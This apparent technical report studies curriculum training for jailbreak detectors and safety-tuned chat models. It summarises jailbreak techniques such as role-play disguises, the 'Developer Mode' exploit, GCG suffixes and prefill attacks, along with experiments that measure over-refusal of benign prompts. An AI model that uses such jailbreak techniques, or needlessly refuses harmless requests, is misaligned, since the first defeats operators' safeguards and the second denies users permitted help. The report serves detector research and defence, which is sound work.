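# Curriculum training for jailbreak detectors: easy and hard examples, missed attacks and false alarms

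## Jailbreak detectors, their two kinds of error, and what a training curriculum is

A jailbreak detector is a classifier that reads a prompt before a large language model answers it and labels the prompt as an attack or as benign. Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, such as those for malware or another person's medical records. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around this training, for instance by wrapping the request in a role-play. No safety training has held against every such prompt, so operators can place a separate detector, also called a guardrail or guard model, in front of the language model. Related detectors flag prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a model's existing instructions, often from inside a document that the model reads.

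A jailbreak detector can miss an attack or raise a false alarm on a harmless prompt. Most of these errors involve attacks that look harmless or harmless prompts that look like attacks. Developers decide which of these prompts to include in the training data, when to introduce them, and how much weight to give each one. The word "curriculum" has come to cover all of these decisions, although their effects on the two kinds of error differ.

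### From prompt to decision

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) defines a detector as a function that assigns every possible prompt 0 for benign or 1 for malicious. It splits a malicious prompt into an exploit, which is the reusable text that weakens the model's refusals, and a payload, which is the harmful request itself. One popular exploit of 2023 told ChatGPT to act as if it were in "Developer Mode" and ended with a blank space for the payload.

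Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, distinguish guardrails that check the prompt before the model sees it, those that read the model's internal state while it computes, and those that check the finished answer. In their scheme, a guardrail returns either "allow" or "block", and a block replaces the answer with a stock refusal. An attack on a system with a prompt detector succeeds only if the detector allows the prompt and the model then complies, so Wang and colleagues count the share of attacks that pass the guardrail separately from the share that end in a harmful answer.

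Most detectors compute a score and use a threshold to turn it into a decision. One of the simplest scores is perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. Wang and colleagues note that perplexity filters work only against attacks with unreadable strings attached, such as those generated by an automated method called GCG. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) reports that GCG attacks that succeeded against the chat model Vicuna-7B had a perplexity of about 4,063, while successful attacks that the researchers built from tactics found in real chat logs had a perplexity of 8.7. Any threshold between those values stops the GCG attacks but lets the fluent ones through.

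Trained classifiers usually give a prompt a score between 0 and 1, which is the estimated probability that it is an attack. The operator then picks a threshold, as with the spam filter in Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*. In this report, a detector flags any prompt that scores at or above the threshold.

### Missed attacks, false alarms and the error curve

The false-negative rate is the share of attacks that the detector misses, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign prompts that it flags. The true-positive rate, or recall, is one minus the false-negative rate. Each of these rates is calculated over attacks alone or benign prompts alone, so none of them changes when attacks become rarer or more common. Precision, the share of flagged prompts that are attacks, does change, because flagged prompts can include both kinds.

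Suppose a detector gives five attacks the scores 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.45 and 0.30, and gives five benign prompts the scores 0.05, 0.10, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.85. At a threshold of 0.25, it catches all the attacks and raises three false alarms. At 0.5, it misses the attacks at 0.45 and 0.30 and raises two false alarms. At 0.7, it raises one false alarm and misses the same two attacks, because no attack scores between 0.5 and 0.7. With thousands of prompts, attacks score throughout the range, so raising the threshold nearly always means missing more of them.

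The error curve, or ROC curve, plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. The three thresholds above give three points on one curve: 100 percent of attacks caught at a 60 percent false-positive rate, 60 percent caught at 40 percent, and 60 percent caught at 20 percent. Changing the threshold moves the detector to another point on the curve but doesn't change how it ranks the ten prompts.

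Now suppose that further training lowers the benign score of 0.85 to 0.40 and leaves the other nine scores alone.

| Threshold | Missed attacks | False alarms before | False alarms after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

This time the curve itself has improved. With the new scores, a threshold of 0.45 catches four attacks and raises one false alarm. With the old scores, any threshold that caught four attacks also raised at least two false alarms. The area under the curve, which is the share of attack–benign pairs in which the attack has the higher score, rises from 19 pairs out of 25 to 21. At a threshold of 0.25, however, the operator would notice no difference.

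The last two columns show F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is twice their product divided by their sum. Many papers report only F1, but it combines the two kinds of error into one figure, so a reader can't tell which of them went down. Of the three thresholds in the table, 0.25 has the highest F1 both before and after the change, even though the detector flags three in five harmless prompts at that threshold. Accuracy is even more misleading when attacks are rare. In an example from Google, a useless classifier that never predicts a class making up 1 percent of cases is still 99 percent accurate.

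A fairer comparison fixes the rate of one error and reports the rate of the other. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of prompts and tested it on later ones. It missed 2.0 percent of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, and about 4 percent at a rate of 0.1 percent, which gives two points on its curve. PromptGuard, a detector from Meta, missed 13.1 percent of the attacks at the 1 percent rate, so its curve is lower at that point. The comparison favours Piet and colleagues' detector, which had trained on prompts from the same collection. If each detector had run at its own default threshold, one might have raised fewer false alarms only because its threshold was higher. Which point on the curve an operator should choose depends on the consequences of each error and on how rare attacks are in real traffic.

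### Four kinds of training prompt

Detectors learn from labelled prompts, most of which can be sorted by whether the request is harmful and whether it is disguised. *WildTeaming at Scale* introduced WildJailbreak, a dataset organised this way. It contains about 262,000 prompts with responses. The plain prompts are called "vanilla" and the disguised ones "adversarial".

| Kind | Illustration from WildJailbreak | Training prompts |
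|---|---|---|
| Plain, harmful | A request to diagnose the user's symptoms and say whether they amount to a psychotic disorder | 50,050 |
| Plain, benign | A question about how to avoid bacteria when preparing raw sushi | 50,050 |
| Disguised, harmful | A supposed memory-recovery project that asks a "medical AI" to fill in a named woman's therapy records | 82,728 |
| Disguised, benign | A question in "coded language" about why left-handed people face bias at work | 78,706 |

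GPT-4 wrote the plain prompts. The harmful ones cover 13 categories of risk, and the benign ones either share keywords with unsafe prompts or touch on sensitive subjects harmlessly. To make the disguised prompts, the researchers collected jailbreak tactics from logs of real conversations and grouped them into about 5,700 clusters. Language models then rewrote each plain harmful prompt using two to seven randomly chosen tactics, and filters removed rewrites that had strayed from the subject or were no longer harmful. The plain benign prompts were rewritten in the same way, because if only harmful prompts were disguised, a model could flag them just by recognising the disguise.

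The researchers tested this on chat models, where the counterpart of a false alarm is a needless refusal. They fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on general instructions plus various parts of WildJailbreak. The model trained on all four kinds of prompt refused 1.6 percent of disguised benign test prompts and complied with 1.7 percent of disguised attacks. A version trained on the harmful prompts alone complied with only 0.2 percent of the attacks but refused 54.4 percent of the disguised benign prompts. On XSTest, a set of plain benign prompts that look unsafe, this version refused 10.0 percent and the first model 8.8 percent, so a test without disguised benign prompts would have missed most of the increase in needless refusals. A version trained only on plain prompts made the opposite error and complied with 57.5 percent of the disguised attacks. All of these differences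 come from which prompts were present, since the experiment did not vary their order.

*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) used the same grid to train a detector. Its prompt-only synthetic data has 10,451 plain harmful prompts, 3,086 plain benign, 11,289 disguised harmful and 11,411 disguised benign, and the training set also includes prompts from real users and older datasets. WildGuard labels prompts by whether they are harmful, disguised or not. Piet and colleagues instead count a prompt as a jailbreak only if it is a reusable exploit that works with any payload, and they kept about a third of the 2,674 prompts they reviewed from an existing jailbreak collection. A plain request for something dangerous therefore counts as an attack in WildGuard but not under their definition. People also disagree when applying a single definition. The three annotators who labelled each item in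 WildGuard's test set reached a kappa of 0.55 on whether a prompt was harmful, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Labelling errors can therefore make a reported false-positive rate of a fraction of a percent unreliable.

Detectors have the most difficulty with two corners of the grid, hard attacks and hard benign prompts. A hard attack is one that the current detector misses or classifies with low confidence, and it is usually disguised. A hard benign prompt is harmless but resembles an attack in its words, form or topic. For example, "How to kill a Python process?", from Rao and colleagues, is plainly worded but shares a verb with violent requests. Systematic false alarms on such prompts are called over-flagging or over-defense. Many papers call a hard benign prompt a "hard negative", but some others use that term for a missed attack.

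### What a curriculum is

The idea of training a neural network on easy examples first goes back at least to the early 1990s. Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, gave it a formal definition. Let P(z) be the distribution of examples on which the model should eventually train, and let λ run from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end. At each step every example z has a weight W(z; λ) between 0 and 1, and the model trains on the reweighted distribution

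Q(z; λ) ∝ W(z; λ) · P(z).

At λ = 1 all weights equal 1, so Q equals P. The sequence is a curriculum if, as λ increases to 1, the entropy of Q rises, meaning the training examples become more varied, and the weight of an example never falls. For a jailbreak detector, this might mean starting with blunt attacks and everyday questions, then adding role-plays and alarming-sounding benign prompts while keeping the early material. People often also call it a curriculum when a second stage uses only hard prompts, but that doesn't meet this definition because the weights of the easy prompts fall to zero.

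Bengio and colleagues deliberately left open what makes an example easy. Later work split the idea into two parts, and a curriculum now usually means a difficulty score plus a schedule that sets when examples of each difficulty enter training. *A Survey on Curriculum Learning* (2020) calls these the "difficulty measurer" and the "training scheduler", and *Training Dynamics for Curriculum Learning* (Christopoulou, Lampouras and Iacobacci, 2022) calls them a scoring function and a pacing function.

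Besides pace, schedules differ in whether they keep using earlier examples. *Disentangling Curriculum Learning in NLP* (Toborek, Seiffarth and colleagues, 2026) analysed 107 strategies from 90 papers on language processing and found that most keep an example available once they have introduced it. Others divide the examples into separate buckets and drop each bucket when they move to the next. Both kinds go from easy to hard, but in the last phase the first trains on all the examples and the second only on the hard ones. Researchers often choose the first because it reduces forgetting, which could cause a detector to start missing plain attacks again.

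### How to score difficulty

The simplest way to score difficulty is by type of attack. A developer labels plain requests easy and disguised ones hard, or counts the tactics in a prompt. Developers can score benign prompts in the same way. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) divides its harmless test sentences into three levels by whether they contain one, two or three words typical of prompt injections, such as "ignore". This kind of score needs no model, but it relies on a human guess about which prompts will be hard for a detector. For example, an elaborate role-play may be quite easy if it appears hundreds of times in the training data.

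A developer can also measure a prompt's difficulty by running several detectors on it, or one detector several times if its output varies, and taking the share of wrong labels. The detector's confidence gives a finer measure from a single run. The developer can use either the distance between the detector's score and the threshold or the training loss, which grows as the detector assigns less probability to the correct label. If a disguised prompt has a known plain original, the developer can instead use the distance between the two, measured as the number of edits or the gap between their embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent texts.

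These scores can disagree, even when both measure confidence, as the ten toy prompts show. The benign prompt at 0.85 is the hardest by loss, because the detector gives the correct label a probability of only 0.15, but it ranks sixth by distance from a threshold of 0.5, behind the attack at 0.45 and four others. A developer who selects only prompts near the threshold would therefore miss the worst false alarm in the set. Selecting by loss would include it, but mislabelled prompts also produce high loss. If the prompt at 0.85 is really an attack that an annotator marked as benign, extra training on it will make the detector worse. Toborek and colleagues found that some curricula treat noisy or unreliable examples as "hard" for this reason, and so combine ordering by difficulty with data cleaning.

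A difficulty score can stay fixed or change during training. Fixed scores are easier to interpret, because if the developer remeasures difficulty at each stage, an attack that was hard earlier may now be easy. A change in average difficulty can then come from the schedule, the detector's progress, or both.

### Order, composition, weighting and threshold

Order is the sequence in which the detector is trained on a given set of examples. Composition is which prompts the set contains and how many of each kind. Weighting is how much each example affects the model's parameters. The threshold is applied after training and does not change the parameters.

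Sampling and weighting are partly interchangeable. Toborek and colleagues describe an example's expected contribution at a given stage as proportional to p × w, where p is the probability of drawing the example and w is the factor that multiplies its loss. Drawing hard benign prompts twice as often therefore gives them the same expected contribution as doubling their loss. Leaving a prompt out of training sets its contribution to zero at every stage.

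One result in the paper by Bengio and colleagues is about the composition of the training data, though it could be mistaken for one about order. They trained a simple linear classifier on 50 artificial points from two overlapping clouds. Training only on the "easy" points, those on the correct side of the best possible boundary, lowered the error from 17.1 to 16.3 percent on average over 50 runs. The hard points were left out rather than added later, and Bengio and colleagues say that this test does not yet involve a curriculum.

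The effects of training order and data composition are especially easy to confuse in jailbreak detectors, because developers often make the hard examples by rewriting the easy ones. Suppose a team trains a detector on plain prompts, adds a second stage with 80,000 disguised versions, and finds fewer missed attacks than before. The second stage changed both the composition of the training data and its order, so either could explain the improvement. To isolate the effect of order, the team would have to train another detector on the same plain and disguised prompts, for the same number of passes, in shuffled order. Toborek and colleagues ask for a similar control whenever a curriculum alters its examples. Few studies of jailbreak detectors include this control, and most direct evidence on whether order helps comes from other kinds of model.

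Training can also have the same effect as changing the threshold. Adding many benign prompts to the training data may lower the detector's scores across the board. If all ten toy scores fall by 0.2 and the threshold stays at 0.5, the detector makes exactly the same errors as the original did at 0.7. False alarms drop from two to one, but the curve does not move. A developer who looks at results for only one threshold cannot tell this apart from a better detector.

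### SFT, DPO and GRPO

Some detectors are small classifiers that output a number. Others are language models that output a verdict as text, and developers train these with the same methods they use for chat models.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) pairs each prompt with a correct answer and adjusts the model to make that answer more probable. For a detector, the answer is the label, sometimes preceded by a written explanation.

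Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the baseline. For a jailbreak detector, a pair can be the right and wrong verdicts on a borderline prompt.

In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model produces several answers to each prompt, a reward function scores them, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely. When every answer in a group gets the same reward, none is above average, so prompts that the detector always gets right or always gets wrong add nothing to the reward signal.

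## Tests of training order in image classifiers, hallucination detectors and chat models

Before jailbreak detectors existed, researchers tested staged training as a defense against attacks on image classifiers. Later experiments covered detectors of false statements and chat models that learn to refuse harmful requests. Most of these experiments changed something besides the order of the examples, such as the strength of the attacks or how often the model saw each example. A 2026 experiment came closest to testing order alone. It showed a moderate gain in two of three chat models and an uncertain gain in the third.

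### Raising attack strength in image classifiers

An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier gives it the wrong label. In adversarial training, developers generate such images throughout training and teach the classifier to label them correctly. They look for the parameters θ that solve

min_θ (1/n) Σᵢ max ℓ(h_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ), with the maximum taken over all xᵢ such that ‖xᵢ − xᵢ⁰‖∞ ≤ ε.

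Here xᵢ⁰ is an original image, yᵢ is its correct label, h_θ is the classifier and ℓ is the loss. No pixel may change by more than ε. The inner maximum represents the strongest possible attack, and the outer minimum represents training the classifier against it. Developers usually approximate the strongest attack with projected gradient descent (PGD), which alters the image in small steps that raise the loss and brings any change larger than ε back within the limit. PGD-20 takes 20 steps. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes only one step and is a weak attack.

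Cai, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, measured difficulty by the number of PGD steps. They trained their classifier first on clean images, then on images attacked with one step, then two, and so on. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they stopped at seven steps. After each pass through the data, they measured the share of validation images that the classifier labelled correctly under every attack up to the current strength. After ten passes without improvement, they restored the best parameters so far and added a step.

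This schedule caused forgetting. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, one network's accuracy against six-step attacks reached almost 100 percent by the end of the seven-step lesson, then fell below 10 percent during the nine-step lesson. Cai and colleagues therefore filled each batch with equal numbers of images at every attack strength up to the current one. They also added quantization, which rounds each pixel to a 4-bit value before classification, leaving the attacker fewer possible images.

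The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that a ResNet-50 network labelled correctly under all the attacks tested, which used up to 100 PGD steps.

| Training | Without quantization | With quantization |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 45.39 | 46.27 |
| Curriculum | 41.09 | 62.78 |
| Mixed strengths, no curriculum | 38.69 | 39.90 |
| Curriculum with mixed strengths | 2.85 | 65.93 |

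The last two rows are the closest to a test of training order, because both kinds of training use attacks of every strength and only one introduces them gradually. The curriculum is 26 points better than the other training with quantization and 36 points worse without it. On SVHN, the curriculum's advantage with quantization was only 3 points for the same type of network. Because the curriculum needs this preprocessing step to avoid collapse, the results are weak evidence for easy-first training in general.

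The network that scored 2.85 percent did much better against attacks of up to seven steps, scoring 73.36 percent compared with 45.78 percent for standard training. It had learned to resist the attacks in its curriculum but had almost no protection against stronger ones. A jailbreak detector could look just as good if its developer tested it only on the kinds of attack in its training schedule.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, objected that the number of steps is a poor measure of difficulty, since extra steps can overshoot the strongest attack. They measured how much room for improvement an attack has left:

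c(x) = ε‖g‖₁ − ⟨x − x⁰, g⟩,

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the altered image x. The value is zero when, for instance, every pixel has already moved as far as the limit allows in the direction that raises the loss. Their method, Dynamic Adversarial Training, starts with a high permitted value and lowers it steadily to zero, and the attack on each image stops when it reaches the permitted value. In a simpler test, they replaced the first 20 of 120 passes of ordinary PGD training with one-step attacks, and the finished classifier became more robust.

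Friendly Adversarial Training makes its training examples harder as the classifier improves, without a preset schedule. In *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) stopped each attack as soon as the classifier gave a wrong label, or up to three steps later. Early in training, an attack succeeds in a step or two, but it needs more steps as the classifier becomes harder to fool.

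Zhang and colleagues compared their CIFAR-10 results with those in the Dynamic paper. All the networks were wide residual networks, much larger than the one in Wang, Ma and colleagues' small-scale tests. C&W is a strong attack by Carlini and Wagner.

| Training | Clean images | PGD-20 | C&W | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.30 | 45.80 | 46.80 | 56.10 |
| Curriculum | 77.43 | 46.06 | 42.28 | 57.17 |
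| Dynamic | 85.03 | 48.70 | 47.27 | 63.53 |
| Friendly, same pixel limit in training as in testing | 89.34 | 46.13 | 46.82 | 65.52 |
| Friendly, twice that limit in training | 87.00 | 49.86 | 48.65 | 65.94 |

The step-count curriculum raised accuracy under PGD-20 by a quarter of a point and lowered accuracy on clean images by almost ten points. The Dynamic method raised PGD-20 accuracy by 2.9 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.3, so the choice of difficulty measure mattered a lot. Network size also mattered. Wang, Ma and colleagues found that on the smaller network, the step-count curriculum raised clean accuracy from 66.31 to 72.40 percent and left PGD-20 accuracy almost unchanged, at 40.12 percent compared with 40.02.

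All of these methods change the training examples as well as their order, because the weak attacks used early in training are different images from the strong attacks that standard training would have used at that point. The finding that applies most directly to jailbreak detectors is that models forget earlier, weaker attacks.

### Random and reversed orders

Under most curricula, the pool of training data grows over time. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2021), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, separated the effect of this growth from the effect of difficulty. They trained image classifiers on thousands of orderings, some from easy to hard, some from hard to easy, and some in random order with a growing pool. On standard datasets, random order did at least as well as the other two. They concluded that any benefit came entirely from the changing size of the training set.

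Wu and colleagues also found two exceptions, short training time and noisy data, where easy-to-hard order helped and hard-to-easy order did not. Both conditions are common for jailbreak detectors, because developers often fine-tune an existing model for only a few passes and annotators often disagree about which prompts are harmful. The exceptions may therefore be more relevant to detectors than the main result, although the experiments used images.

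For text, *Do Data-based Curricula Work?* agrees with the main result. It describes experiments with several measures of difficulty and several sampling rules on BERT and T5, two language models that developers often fine-tune for classification. The curricula rarely helped, and random sampling usually did as well or better.

*The Order Is The Message* (2026) disputes how much such experiments show about order. Wu and colleagues reshuffled the examples within each stage, so the classifier never saw a fixed sequence. According to the paper, a consistent sequence affects training in ways that reshuffling cancels out, whether or not the sequence runs from easy to hard. If so, comparing a fixed easy-to-hard order with ordinary shuffling changes both whether the order is fixed and whether it runs from easy to hard. A fair control would also include a random order that stays the same in every pass.

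### A curriculum for a hallucination detector

A hallucination detector reads a source text, a question and an answer, and decides whether the answer is factual or made up. Like a jailbreak detector, it sorts inputs into two classes and can make two kinds of error, misses and false alarms. In *Teaching with Lies*, Pandit, Vinod and colleagues (2025) built a detector called HaluCheck by training Llama models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters with DPO. Their 17,000 training pairs came from MedHallu, a set of medical questions, and HaluEval, a more general set.

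A separate fact-checking model called MiniCheck scored the difficulty of each hallucinated answer by estimating the probability that the source text supported it. A false answer with a high score is hard to spot. Pandit and colleagues discarded answers that scored below 0.25 and trained on the rest in order from lowest to highest score.

| Model | Test set | F1, random selection | F1, curriculum |
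|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | MedHallu | 0.528 | 0.664 |
| 1 billion parameters | HaluEval | 0.446 | 0.611 |
| 3 billion parameters | MedHallu | 0.694 | 0.759 |
| 3 billion parameters | HaluEval | 0.631 | 0.753 |

These gains are large, but Pandit and colleagues do not establish that both versions trained on the same examples. They describe a comparison with "random selection of negative samples" and contrast their staged hallucinations with "a grab-bag of arbitrary failures". The random version may therefore have trained on different hallucinated answers, including the easy ones that the curriculum discarded.

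Another of their experiments gives a rough idea of how much the discarding could explain. When they kept every answer and still trained from easy to hard, the smaller model's F1 on MedHallu was 0.622. If the random version differed only in its order and in keeping the easy answers, discarding those answers would account for about 4 of the 14 points and order for about 9. That condition is a guess, and they report only one result for each version, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

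F1 also doesn't show how missed hallucinations and false alarms each changed. On MedHallu, the smaller curriculum model had a precision of 0.511, an accuracy of 0.527 and an F1 of 0.664. These figures imply that it flagged about 95 percent of the hallucinated answers and about 88 percent of the true ones. Flagging every answer would give a slightly higher F1, 0.667, on a test set split evenly between the classes. Much of the apparent improvement could therefore come from flagging more answers, which a lower threshold would also achieve. The larger model separated the two classes much better. Its figures imply that it caught 69 percent of hallucinations and raised false alarms on 13 percent of true answers. Pandit and colleagues give no precision for the random versions, so readers can't tell which error the curriculum reduced.

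### Five schedules for a chat model

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) compared five training schedules on the same preference data. They used DPO to teach three chat models of 8 to 9 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests, starting from versions that lacked the usual built-in refusals. Each training example had a prompt, a safe answer to prefer and an unsafe answer to reject.

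Much of the public data for this purpose was mislabeled. In one source, 82 percent of the "preferred" answers were unsafe, and in the other, 87 percent of the "rejected" answers were safe. Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to filter 92,840 pairs down to 10,931 and used the filtered set for all five schedules.

They scored difficulty by asking how close the untrained model already was to the safe answer. For each prompt xᵢ, the model wrote its own answer ŷᵢ, and a small sentence encoder turned that answer, the safe answer yᵢ⁺ and the unsafe answer yᵢ⁻ into embeddings e. The margin is the difference between two cosine similarities:

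mᵢ = cos(e(ŷᵢ), e(yᵢ⁺)) − cos(e(ŷᵢ), e(yᵢ⁻)).

If the model's answer has a similarity of 0.8 to the safe answer and 0.3 to the unsafe one, the margin is 0.5 and the pair is easy. Similarities of 0.4 and 0.7 give a margin of −0.3, so the pair is hard. Kumar and colleagues computed the margins once, before training, and sorted the pairs from highest margin to lowest.

Their own schedule, Staged-Competence, divides the sorted pairs into three equal buckets and trains on one bucket at a time. Within a stage, the model at first sees only the easiest part of the bucket. The share available at step t of T is

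c(t) = √((1 − c₀²)·t/T + c₀²), with c₀ = 0.01.

Half the bucket is available a quarter of the way through the stage, and all of it is available by the end. Later stages do not reuse the easier buckets.

After each stage, the current model also replaces DPO's frozen reference model. If the reference stays the same, a pair gives less and less training signal as the model learns to separate the pair's two answers. Right after a replacement, the two models are identical, so that separation is again measured from zero and every pair gives a strong signal. Replacing the reference changes the training objective, which is separate from changing the order, composition or weighting of the training data.

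Kumar and colleagues took reference-model updates from Curri-DPO, which Pattnaik and colleagues developed to make chat models more helpful. In the original method, a judge ranks four answers to each prompt from R₁ to R₄. The pair (R₁, R₄) is easy because the gap in quality is wide, (R₁, R₃) is medium and (R₁, R₂) is hard. The labels are relative to each prompt, so one prompt's "easy" pair may be harder than another's "hard" pair. The 2026 comparison kept Curri-DPO's three stages, reference updates and shuffling within stages, but used the same single-pair data as for the other schedules.

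The last three columns of the table average the published results over the three models. The first of these gives the percentage of harmful answers on three benchmarks, whose harmful requests differ from the training prompts. The other two give the success rates of GCG and of the prefill attack, in which the attacker writes the opening of a harmful answer and the model continues it.

| Schedule | Order | Reference updated | Harmful answers | Prefill | GCG |
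|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | Shuffled | No | 23.5 | 45.3 | 23.9 |
| Sequential | Fixed, easy to hard | No | 19.3 | 40.8 | 18.9 |
| Sqrt-Competence | Growing pool, easiest first | No | 13.9 | 33.2 | 14.6 |
| Curri-DPO | Three stages, shuffled within each | Yes | 19.1 | 34.9 | 19.4 |
| Staged-Competence | Three stages, growing pool in each | Yes | 9.9 | 22.6 | 8.8 |

Only the first two rows differ solely in the order of the training pairs. Sorting the pairs lowered the rate of harmful answers by about 4 percentage points on average. The rate fell from 22.2 to 16.5 percent on LLaMA-3-8B and from 10.3 to 7.0 percent on Yi-1.5-9B, and these differences were mostly larger than the variation across three training runs. On Qwen3-8B it fell from 38.1 to 34.5 percent, but results for standard training on this model varied by 5 to 10 points between runs, so the difference could be due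 to chance.

This is the best evidence in the group that order alone can matter, but it does not show which feature of the order was responsible. The sequential schedule was both fixed and easy-first, and Kumar and colleagues did not compare it with a fixed random order. They also did not test a hard-to-easy order or a pool that grows in random order, the two conditions that undermined the case for curricula in Wu and colleagues' image experiments.

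Sqrt-Competence changes the weighting of the examples as well as their order, which may also contribute to its larger gain. Suppose training draws each batch evenly from the available pool. A pair with difficulty rank d, where 0 is the easiest and 1 the hardest, becomes available when t/T is about d². As the pool keeps growing, the pair is drawn less often, and its expected number of appearances over the whole run is about 2(1 − d) times the average. The easiest pairs appear twice as often as they would under shuffling, and the hardest almost never appear. Some of the benefit may come from giving less weight to hard pairs that are mislabelled, since GPT-4o-mini sometimes called an unsafe answer safe in a check against human judgements.

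The gains also depended on the test Kumar and colleagues used. They measured how often the trained model gave the safe answer a higher probability than the unsafe one on held-out pairs from the same sources as the training data. Standard and sequential training differed by at most half a point on this test, and all five schedules were within about three points of one another. Large differences appeared only on unfamiliar prompts and under attack. If detectors behave similarly, a test set from the same collection as the training data could miss most of a schedule's effect.

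Kumar and colleagues tested only standard DPO and Staged-Competence against three more jailbreaks, which search for a new prompt or suffix against each trained model. Over all five attacks, the average success rate fell from 37.4 to 20.9 percent. The reduction was largest on Yi-1.5-9B, from 30.8 to 8.8 percent. On LLaMA-3-8B, the two methods were within one standard deviation of each other under PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request. When the researchers repeated the training on the ordinary versions of the three models, which already refused most harmful requests, the largest change on any benchmark was from 6.7 to 3.8 percent.

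The over-refusal results also cover only these two methods. On XSTest, the set of plain benign prompts that look unsafe, needless refusals rose from 0.1 to 0.3 percent on LLaMA-3-8B, stayed at zero on Qwen3-8B and fell from 1.6 to 1.1 percent on Yi-1.5-9B. Staged-Competence therefore did not gain its safety by refusing this kind of prompt. But XSTest is a limited check, since it missed most of the increase in needless refusals in the WildJailbreak experiments. Kumar and colleagues did not test disguised benign prompts, so a large increase in refusals of those prompts could have gone unnoticed.

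### The hardest half of the prompts

In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) studied how to select training examples. They tested whether a chat model learns more from the hardest half of a set of attacks than from a random half. They also tested disguised benign prompts.

Gupta and colleagues gave 5,000 disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak to Llama models of 8 billion and 3 billion parameters and sampled 64 answers to each prompt. Three guard models voted on whether each answer was harmful. The researchers measured a prompt's difficulty by the share of its answers that were harmful. They kept only prompts that sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, much as some detector developers choose examples of medium difficulty for GRPO. About half the prompts never succeeded, which left 2,388 for the larger model and 2,488 for the smaller.

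For each remaining prompt, they chose one of the model's own harmless answers as the target for supervised fine-tuning. One version of the model trained on the hardest half of the prompts and another on a random half. Two more versions trained on the same attacks, alternated with an equal number of disguised benign prompts, each paired with a helpful answer. The table shows percentages on WildJailbreak's test prompts.

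| Training | 8B: attacks that succeeded | 8B: benign prompts refused | 3B: attacks that succeeded | 3B: benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 22.4 | 20.1 | 14.3 |
| Random half | 3.1 | 78.6 | 0.9 | 91.4 |
| Hardest half | 2.1 | 83.8 | 1.1 | 90.0 |
| Random half with benign prompts | 7.9 | 30.0 | 6.8 | 52.4 |
| Hardest half with benign prompts | 5.1 | 49.0 | 3.4 | 66.2 |

Without benign prompts, training on either half made the models refuse almost anything that looked like a jailbreak. Adding benign prompts cut needless refusals by 24 to 49 points but raised successful attacks by 2 to 6 points. The choice of half affected needless refusals less than adding benign prompts did. In the runs that included benign prompts, the larger model let through 2.8 fewer attacks per hundred when trained on the hardest half, but refused 19 more harmless prompts per hundred. The same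 pattern appeared in the smaller model and on a second set of disguised benign prompts.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that the random half contains easier attacks from which the model learns finer distinctions, but did not test this explanation. The two versions also differed in training order, since only the hardest-half version trained on its prompts from hardest to easiest. Gupta and colleagues trained each version once, and chose the halfway cut-off after looking at how difficulty was distributed.

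Stopping more attacks while needlessly refusing more harmless requests resembles the effect of lowering a detector's threshold. A chat model has no simple threshold that would bring the two versions to the same rate of needless refusals, so it remains unclear whether the version trained on the hardest half would still stop more attacks at that rate. For two jailbreak detectors, a developer could settle the question by comparing them at the same false-positive rate.

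### When attacks and benign prompts can both be hard

Every experiment here that ranked examples by difficulty ranked either one class or matched pairs. The image experiments varied the strength of attacks, Pandit and colleagues scored only the hallucinated answers, and Gupta and colleagues ranked only the harmful prompts. A jailbreak detector also needs hard benign prompts, and ranking both classes together by difficulty creates a problem that did not arise in these experiments.

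Sorting a detector's training prompts by difficulty can change the balance between attacks and benign prompts at each stage, because each prompt has only one label. Suppose a developer sorts 1,000 attacks and 1,000 benign prompts together, and 700 of the easier 1,000 are benign because everyday questions are easy to recognise. The first stage is then 70 percent benign and the second is 70 percent attacks. This does not happen with the preference data that Kumar and colleagues used, because every pair contains a safe and an unsafe answer.

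A detector that adapts fully to the second stage will score prompts as if attacks were more common than they were in the full set. The odds it assigns to an attack rise by a factor of 7/3, so a prompt that would have scored 0.5 now scores 0.7. At any fixed threshold, missed attacks fall and false alarms rise, even if the detector ranks the prompts no better. The developer could avoid this by sorting attacks and benign prompts separately and keeping their ratio constant throughout training.

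The image experiments offer little guidance on false alarms for a related reason. The classifiers have no "attack" label, so mistaking a clean picture of a cat for a dog is not a false alarm, and high accuracy on clean images is not equivalent to a low false-positive rate. Nobody had selected the clean pictures for their resemblance to attacks, either.

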